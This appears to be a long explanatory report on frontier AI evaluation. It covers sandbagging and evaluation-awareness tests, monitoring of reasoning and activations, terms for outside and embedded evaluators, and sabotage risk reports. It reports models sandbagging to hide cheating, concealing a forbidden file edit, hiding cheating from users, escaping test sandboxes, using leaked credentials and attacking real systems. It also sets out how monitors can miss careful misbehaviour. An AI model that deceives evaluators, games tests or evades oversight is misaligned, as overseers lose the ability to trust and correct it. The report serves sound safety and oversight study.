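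An evaluator can test for sandbagging by giving a model a reason to score badly and checking whether its accuracy is lower than it is without that incentive. In Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, the context implied that a high score might block the model's deployment or trigger *unlearning*, which is training to remove an ability. In one task, the model had an incentive to score below 50% but answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. On two variants of another test, it scored 100% both with and without the incentive.

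In 2025, *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities that would help it pursue a long-term goal. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that didn't sandbag on any of Apollo Research's tasks of this type.

However, the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of the samples with the incentive, compared with 0% in the comparison condition. In some samples, the model explicitly described it as a sandbagging or deception test. The model presumably recognised the test because of the incentive.

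The high score could therefore mean that GPT-5.5 doesn't sandbag, or that it recognised a test of sandbagging and gave the answers that would pass. Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations for the 52% of samples in which the model showed signs of recognising the test. Even if every wrong answer came from the other 48%, the model would still have been right in about 99% of those samples (1 − 0.004/0.48). So the result doesn't depend entirely on samples in which the model voiced suspicion, although it may sometimes have recognised the test without mentioning it.

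The test also can't show what the model would do if it believed the incentive completely. But it shows that the model could answer these questions, because sandbagging can't produce a near-perfect score on a sound test. In a capability evaluation, the scores that need investigating are the unexpectedly low ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy also didn't drop when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. In about 70% of samples from one of Apollo's sandbagging assessments, the model was completely wrong about what the test was for. A model that knows it is being tested may therefore adjust its behaviour in the wrong direction, so evaluators can't assume that awareness always makes it look safer.

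A model can also hold back to hide that it cheated. *Overview*, by hugobowne, summarises a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had used leaked answers to train some unfairly accurate models, then submitted a less accurate one so that the result would look less suspicious. An evaluator who saw only the final score would have missed both the cheating and the sandbagging.

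Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 inside the company found no sandbagging. But its *System Card* (2026) ranks the model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the absence of observed sandbagging slightly less reassuring. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects monitoring to catch deliberate sandbagging eventually, but is less confident about models that underperform from something like a lack of motivation. Such a model's reasoning might contain no decision to hold back, so a reviewer would have nothing obvious to find.

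### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness causes the most trouble in tests of propensity. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. They asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports the study's best results as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. Each figure is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.

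Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer or more varied transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. They also found two sources of measurement error. Needham and colleagues had chosen their questions to suit GPT-4.1, which could lower other models' scores by up to 0.08. The choice of model that wrote the replies in the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like those transcripts seemed. An evaluator should therefore choose the questions separately for each model and, where possible, use real conversations with models from the same family.

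These experiments measure whether a model can recognise a test when someone asks. Whether it considers the question unprompted is a different matter, and the two can move in opposite directions. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's tests of two Claude models:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
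| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |

An evaluator who counted only spontaneous mentions would have thought that awareness had fallen.

The rate also depends on the test. According to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted by Ivanov, Apollo observed so much voiced awareness of being tested in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for the model and thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour.

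OpenAI's figures are also hard to compare. Its report on GPT-5.5 gives a rate of 22.1% for voiced awareness of alignment tests, while its report on GPT-5.6 gives 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two GPT-5.5 figures may come from different checkpoints, tests or thresholds. A buyer should compare rates only when they come from the same set of tests.

In its August risk report, Anthropic accepted that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe and may understand more about how people monitor them. In November, the company found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic said this makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in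 real use.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. They also cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The effect probably varies by model and task, so an evaluator has to measure it for the model under test.

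### Remedies and their limits

The most obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, which removes clues such as invented company names and implausibly convenient evidence. But it acknowledges that simulated deployments never perfectly match real ones, and that choosing transcripts in which the model doesn't voice awareness of being tested isn't enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. It therefore plans to keep other lines of evidence that don't depend on realistic tests.

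#### Reading the reasoning

Written reasoning can reveal what a model's actions don't. In AISI's tests of whether GPT-5.6 Sol could secretly do something unwanted during a legitimate task, monitors given only its actions were much less reliable than those also given its reasoning. The monitors did especially well with the full reasoning instead of a summary.

This method fails if the model leaves the relevant thoughts out of its written reasoning. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had some control over this reasoning but couldn't yet reliably sustain a subtle hidden strategy without being detected. AISI also measured how much maths the model could do without writing any reasoning down. Its time horizon on such problems was 3.6 minutes, compared with 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. These times are short, but evaluators should track them because a model that can do more without written reasoning is harder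 to monitor.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less trustworthy. If a developer penalises a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it down. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding this kind of training. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that grading had put considerable pressure on its models' reasoning.

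#### Looking inside the model

Evaluators with white-box access can examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic used a tool called an activation verbaliser to translate Claude Mythos Preview's activations into words. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a scenario about sponsored content in which the tool indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test of advertising integrity, though nothing in its output suggested this. Such tools can also expose concealment. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an early version of the model gave itself permission to edit a file, then removed the evidence and described this as innocent tidying. Researchers found internal signs of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment".

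These readings are hard to check because nobody knows independently what the model had recognised. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case where the answer was known. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that print the symbol § whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training largely stopped the model from discussing tests in its reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. The researchers then tried to predict from the model's activations when the symbol would appear, using ten simple classifiers, 22 versions of a method that translates activations into likely words, and models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. No method consistently did better than chance.

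The result is discouraging, but it comes from a single fairly small model. The symbol was also a better sign of exam questions than of safety tests. When told that it belonged to the invented family, the model printed the symbol in 99.7% of answers on the knowledge test MMLU but only 5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The study therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's tools fail on Claude, but it does mean that a reading of "no awareness detected" has little value until someone has tested the tool on cases where the answer is known.

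Researchers can also alter a model's activations so that it treats a test more like real use, then see whether it behaves worse. If it does, awareness of being tested probably made the original result look too good. The change may also affect other behaviour, so evaluators need to check that the model still performs ordinary tasks normally.

#### Using real conversations

OpenAI takes users' de-identified conversations with an earlier model, removes the final reply from each and has the new model write another. A program then labels the new replies. Because the users' requests are real, the new model has fewer clues that it is being tested.

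On coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something in about 0.25% of cases that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and inventing research results.

The method has several weaknesses. Patterns of use change, and evaluators may not be able to recreate all the files and tools from the original conversation. The earlier model's writing also remains in the transcript. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model affected how test-like a conversation seemed even after they replaced its last nine messages.

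Replayed conversations are also poor at revealing very rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no examples. Monitoring after release covers far more conversations, including situations the evaluators didn't anticipate, but it may find a problem only after it has caused harm.

### Whether visible misbehaviour is reassuring

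In a post that OpenAI had the right to review before publication, METR called GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported them. METR argued that if the company can catch this kind of misbehaviour, it would probably also notice more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

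Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. GPT-5.6 Sol described its cheating openly in its reasoning even when it hid the cheating from users. OpenAI also chose not to train against that reasoning, which puts less pressure on the model to disguise its intentions. This suggests that monitors can catch at least some of this model's concealment.

But catching careless misbehaviour is weak evidence that a monitor would also catch careful misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 90% of careless attempts and 10% of careful ones would report plenty of careless attempts, but it would have a 59% chance of missing all of five careful ones. Its reports would show that it works to some extent, but not how well it catches careful attempts, which matter most.

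Events later in the summer also showed that a company can miss quite blatant misbehaviour. In August, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a letter from members of Congress to Anthropic about three incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked outside companies without its knowledge. Anthropic found the incidents in a review of 141,006 evaluation runs that it began after OpenAI's security incident. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no others.

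OpenAI had a similar problem. After its agents reached Hugging Face's systems in July, a retrospective analysis found that a training run behind the model involved had already included searches for hidden files and evaluation code. Kumari notes that OpenAI didn't conclude that the models knew they were being tested. These incidents considerably limit METR's argument, though they don't disprove it. Visible misbehaviour is reassuring about monitoring only if the company notices it quickly and doesn't need an outside incident to start looking.

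Anthropic's newer models may be an example of the second part of METR's argument. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is a large improvement if it carries over to real use. But Mythos 5.2 also voices more suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models, so part of the drop may have occurred because it was better at recognizing the test.

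Evaluators can compare escape rates between transcripts where the model says it suspects a test and transcripts where it doesn't. Similarly low rates in both groups would suggest real improvement, though unstated suspicion could still affect the comparison. A much higher rate in the transcripts without stated suspicion would suggest that the model behaves better when it recognises a test. It also helps to know what the developer changed, because fixing training tasks that rewarded cheating is more likely to reduce cheating, while penalising suspicious reasoning is more likely to hide it.

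A more direct check is to plant misbehaviour and measure how much of it the monitors find. An evaluator could instruct a model to cheat as subtly as possible in a few hundred runs, mix these with ordinary runs and ask the monitoring team to find them. If the team still catches most of the planted cases while reports of natural ones fall, it is more likely that the model's behaviour has improved. If the team misses most of them, the fall in reports is little evidence of improvement. The planted cheating may still be easier to spot than what a future model would do. Testing a company's own monitoring this way also requires deep access to its internal systems, which METR considers impossible in a traditional evaluation before release.

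## Letting outside evaluators test a model before release

Developers who test their own model choose the tests, score them and decide what to publish. In outside testing, a third party chooses and scores the tests, and sometimes helps decide what to publish. This makes the results more independent, but outside evaluators usually have less access and less time than the developer's staff. How far readers can rely on a published result therefore depends heavily on the terms the evaluators worked under.

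### How an engagement runs

The two sides first agree on what the outsiders will do. OpenAI distinguished three kinds of work in November 2025.

- In an *independent evaluation*, outsiders apply their own methods and reach their own conclusion about an ability or a risk.
- In a *methodology review*, they examine the developer's methods and results without repeating the measurements, as they did for gpt-oss. OpenAI recorded which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others.
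- In *expert probing*, specialists try the model on problems from their own field and fill in a survey.

OpenAI used expert probing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Biology experts worked through their own scenarios with a *helpful-only* model, which answers even harmful requests, then scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Because these scores are experts' opinions about novices, watching real novices attempt tasks with and without the model would give stronger evidence. However, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes such studies as too slow to run in every area of concern.

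A company could truthfully write that "outside experts assessed the model" after any of the three, but only an independent evaluation gives the public a measurement that the developer did not design or carry out.

#### The contract

Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see anything confidential. Under the sample terms OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, any work the tester produces with those models, and the terms of the agreement itself. The tester also has to submit publications to OpenAI for written approval.

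The definition of an unreleased model includes early versions and snapshots. If a tester found a serious flaw in a snapshot and OpenAI then released a different version, the finding would still be confidential. Under one of the excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model would probably be obsolete by then.

#### The testing window

Outside evaluators often get a week or two to test a model before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the dates from developers' and evaluators' reports. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 over eight days. AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before the launch.

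AISI's early guide describes three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result in one tier leads to more intensive work in the next. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Adding manual work, such as new attack strategies, takes another one to two weeks. Full expert red teaming and studies with human participants can take several weeks. An evaluator with seven days could find a warning sign in the automated tests and have no time to follow it up.

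#### Draft, review and publication

The evaluators share preliminary findings with the developer. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten days after receiving the first version. This helps both sides because the developer may notice mistakes in how the evaluators set up the model, and it can start fixing real problems.

The developer then reviews the draft before publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before they become public. A delay makes sense for a jailbreak that criminals could copy, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives its users, since publication would help those users more than attackers.

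The public usually sees the result twice, as a summary in the developer's safety report and as a longer report by the evaluators.

### The terms of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol test

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example because METR described the conditions in detail. OpenAI provided:

- the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, both through a programming interface
- the model's raw reasoning
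- a guide to setting up Codex
- updated answers to questions about key safety claims, from a questionnaire METR had used in an earlier pilot

METR could use the version without guardrails to measure the model's ability with less interference from refusals, and it could check the raw reasoning for cheating. The list of what METR received doesn't include the model's weights or earlier versions from training.

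METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. The two organisations had an informal understanding that this review would check for confidential information and would not alter conclusions about safety. METR states that it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review. It could freely publish anything that depended only on public information.

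OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It still supports such arrangements as a way to work out how outside evaluation should run before a formal oversight role makes the process harder.

That warning matters even though METR's account gives good reason to believe that OpenAI didn't tamper with this report. If a developer used its right to block a report completely, the public might never learn that the test had happened. Readers see only the reports that developers approved, and this selection effect makes a run of favourable ones weaker evidence than it looks.

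Apollo Research tested the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for deception and sabotage. It reported in *Scheming research* that it found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in recent OpenAI models and pre-release versions. This finding is relative, so if those models were already risky, GPT-5.6 Sol could be equally risky and still get the same result.

### What each kind of access allows

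An evaluator's conclusions can go only as far as the access behind them.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the product as a customer would, with its safeguards on | How the product responds to the inputs tried; a refusal may hide an ability |
| A version without safeguards | Measure dangerous abilities without refusals getting in the way | What an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards, but not how hard they are to defeat |
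| Raw reasoning traces | Read what the model wrote on the way to its answer | Whether a score involved cheating or sandbagging, if the model wrote about it |
| Training checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | Run the same test on several copies | When a behaviour appeared, and whether it later faded |
| Weights | Retrain the model; examine or alter its activations | What a thief with the weights could make it do; stronger evidence about behaviour it normally hides |
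| Documents and staff | Read records and question the people who did the work | Whether the company tests and monitors as it claims, and where problems are likely |

More access of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with the model's weights but no company documents could study the model thoroughly and never learn that the company monitors only half of its internal use of the model.

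#### The case against testing through the interface alone

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that outside evaluators need more than the ability to query a model. A model accepts an enormous number of possible inputs, so an evaluator who can only try some and read the answers may miss the rare ones that cause a failure. An evaluator who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, which makes the search far more efficient. A little retraining can also bring out abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove. Documents about how the developer built and tested the model help the evaluator decide where to look.

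Outside testing may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested the final version shortly before release, while some of the most severe risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before that. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face incident, which a test of the final version could not have caught because it arose much earlier in development.

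#### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. Model weights are very valuable to thieves, and each additional person or computer with access to them increases the risk of a leak. Developers also need to protect their training methods, which are trade secrets. By default, OpenAI gives outsiders only the models and information it intends to make public, but it provides deeper access when a particular evaluation needs it. METR agrees that developers should be able to share technical details in confidence and check reports for accidental disclosures.

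Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that saw them could train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore treats privacy as something both sides need, and explores using cryptography and specialised hardware to protect it. A simpler measure, which OpenAI has used where needed, is for the developer to keep no record of what testers send to the model.

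These reasons support controlling how evaluators work much more than they support withholding information from them. Evaluators can examine weights or training records on the developer's premises and machines without taking a copy away. Casper and colleagues proposed combining deeper access with technical, physical and legal protections. Some limits are still justified, for example on details that would help someone build a weapon, but a developer that cites security should explain why supervised on-site access wouldn't be enough.

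### Government testers

Two government bodies, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST), do much of the official testing. They can use national security knowledge that private evaluators lack. But in its early guide, UK AISI said the science was too immature for its tests to certify a system as safe. It saw its role as checking companies' claims, helping companies improve, and keeping the government informed.

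OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes two useful results from 2025, one of which involved ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a web browser on its user's behalf. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released product. It found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let someone control the computers the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

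AISI started attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 launched. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the software and to others by retraining its filters or changing how it enforced its policies.

The CAISI case shows the value of combining skills. A conventional security test might have found the software flaws, and a red team might have hijacked the agent, but the serious attack required both the flaws and the hijacking. The case also shows the limits of testing before release, since CAISI completed the attack on a product that people were already using. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 before launch but couldn't confirm that the final safeguards stopped it.

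The agreements between OpenAI and the two institutes are voluntary. Government testers gave OpenAI better information for deciding whether to release the model, but OpenAI still made the decision. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, Hashim objected in April 2026 that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer should decide whether a model like GPT-5.5 is safe to release.

### Evaluators inside the company

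After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine its internal records. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the on-site visit grew from two days to six. The team had so much material that it delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which it said had much worse judgement than human researchers.

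On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

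| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; relevant code and data, training records, model checkpoints, approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for its results); a second assessment, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
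| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models | Problems during training, by analysing the models' internals | Researchers working at OpenAI, with what Goodfire calls "deep access" |

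The assessors have different audiences. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in making improvements. Mowshowitz welcomes this but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. METR, by contrast, will set its own priorities within the chosen training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

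#### What the assessors may publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. It may remove confidential information from the public report, but Transluce controls the rest. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an unredacted version, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

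The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will have access to at least one of these models, and the committee will learn what it finds. Outside testers wanted to work inside the company partly because serious problems can arise in such models.

Apollo's agreement has a similar gap for information from staff. Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe Apollo's working conditions as essential. The right improves on OpenAI's 2025 sample contract, which made its own terms confidential.

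UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders would struggle to tell these motives apart, so the promise depends on Apollo reporting each refusal.

#### Whether this is employee-like access

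Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same criticism of the whole programme. She says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages could reveal doubts that never appear in formal documents.

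OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, notes that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* recommends analysing a developer's internal incidents and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. An assessment of a single training run, even the largest, can address these questions only for that run.

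By early December, Apollo was also unhappy with its assignment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". One claim Apollo set out to assess was that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' control. Evidence from one part of one model's training could disprove that claim, but couldn't establish it for the rest of that model's training or for other models.

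The agreements still give outsiders much more access than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Checkpoints and training records could show how a behaviour developed, which the finished model alone cannot. But the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised, and how much weight a report deserves depends on the access its evaluators had.

### The October dismissals

Under Apollo's terms, if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the assessors informally, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This rule may protect trade secrets, but it also prevents a worried employee from talking to the assessors privately. Many staff would already have been nervous about doing so, because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators.

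The three safety researchers OpenAI fired were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning.

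Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the dismissals would teach remaining staff that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

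OpenAI, however, told CNBC (2026) that it had fired the three researchers for violating its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a further statement that an investigation had confirmed the violations. OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. It repeated its commitment to outside assessment and said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter.

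The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't published details of the alleged violations, and the former employees' accounts of what they heard are hard to check. Both sides could also be partly right, since someone whose job is to brief outside investigators may break a rule that nobody had made clear.

Balesni described former colleagues who were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. Such fear makes staff interviews weaker evidence in future evaluations, because an evaluator can't tell whether someone has nothing to report or is afraid to report it. Before interviews begin, the evaluator and the company should therefore agree in writing on what employees may discuss, and the company should promise not to punish anyone who keeps to those rules.

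### Outside testing as a security risk

Outside testers can also cause harm, because they may run a powerful model with weakened safeguards on computers that the developer doesn't control. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its testing partners had let its models act outside their intended test environments.

In the first case, AISI started an evaluation on 25 July in which agents had to break into simulated networks. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse. AISI later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models.

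In one event, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it connected a server holding attack code to the public internet. The code targeted software in the simulated network. The setup didn't work, and AISI found no evidence that an outside system had contacted the server.

AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour. It didn't inform OpenAI until 3 August. Its instructions had named some systems as off limits but hadn't explained how agents could use the open internet, and AISI considers this omission a possible cause.

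The second partner, a private security company called Irregular, told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The invented target's name happened to match a real web address. A model attacked the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and used login details it found there.

Irregular's mistake is in some ways more worrying, because the model was following its instructions as it understood them. Checking the network connection before the test would have prevented the attack, whereas better behaviour by the model might not have. Irregular also reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment, so one tester's mistake can affect several companies.

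These cases are a reason to set higher security standards for outside testers. They are a weaker argument for keeping testing in-house, since OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during an evaluation OpenAI ran itself. OpenAI said it would review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards, when a test must stop, and how quickly partners report problems. A contract should settle these terms, including a deadline in hours for reporting incidents, before the tester receives the model.

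### Reading a published evaluation

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the system tested, its tool access and its harness among the details that published assessments increasingly need to disclose. A reader should also look for the exact claim, the budget, the validity checks and the terms of the engagement. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol does well on most of these points.

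| What to look for | METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Claim: what do the evaluators conclude, and about what? | Ability at software and research tasks is not significantly beyond the best existing models; the tests focused on ability, not alignment |
| System: which version did they test, with which safeguards? | The final version and a railfree one |
| Harness: what software and tools did the model have? | METR's usual agent harness and its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks |
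| Budget: how many tokens, attempts and hours of expert work? | Not given in the report |
| Validity: did they look for cheating, sandbagging, evaluation awareness and broken tasks? | Yes for cheating, with separate estimates for different ways of treating it |
| Terms: what could they see, and who could change or block the report? | A list of the access provided; OpenAI had to approve the post |

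A reader could ask METR for the missing budget, or look for it in METR's description of its usual methods.

If the maker of the firm's coding agent advertises that "independent experts found no serious risk", the firm should ask for the experts' own report, since the maker's summary may leave out the test conditions. It should check whether the experts tested the version on sale or an earlier snapshot, and whether they studied the whole agent or only the model inside it. If they tested only whether the model could help build a biological weapon, the result is no evidence about whether the agent might delete the firm's files.

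The firm should also check the report for anything the evaluators requested but didn't get. Transluce has promised to publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If a report doesn't list these requests, the firm can ask the evaluators whether the developer refused them anything, and whether their contract allows them to answer.

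## Reviewing a company's argument that its risks are low

The firm with the coding agent could read every published test of it and still not know how likely the agent is to cause serious harm, because no one can convert a 16-hour time horizon, or a jailbreak that took six hours to find, into a probability of sabotage. The tests also leave out much of what determines the risk, such as how many copies of the agent are running, what they can access and whether anyone is monitoring them. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic as saying in November 2026 that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on tests someone built.

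In a risk report, a company describes a threat, sets out the steps that lead from the system to the harm, and gives evidence that the system couldn't or wouldn't take those steps. It then describes the safeguards that should prevent the harm if that evidence is wrong. An outside reviewer checks the reasoning and the evidence, usually without running new tests.

The steps can depend on each other, which makes the reasoning hard to check. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would try to sabotage its research, a 20% chance that it is able to, and a 10% chance that the monitors would miss it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.2%. But a model that can plan sabotage is probably also better at avoiding monitors. If the monitors would miss such a model half the time, the risk is 1%, five times as high.

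### How Anthropic builds its case

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first attempt at such an argument and covered its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. It concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. This claim is limited to catastrophic risk, so a coding agent could pass such a review and still regularly delete a customer's files.

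METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the nine pathways to harm that Anthropic considered. For example, a model might plant back doors in code to help future misaligned models, poison future models' training data, or copy itself out of the company. Anthropic listed what made each pathway less likely. It also made three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable on very complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across conversations.

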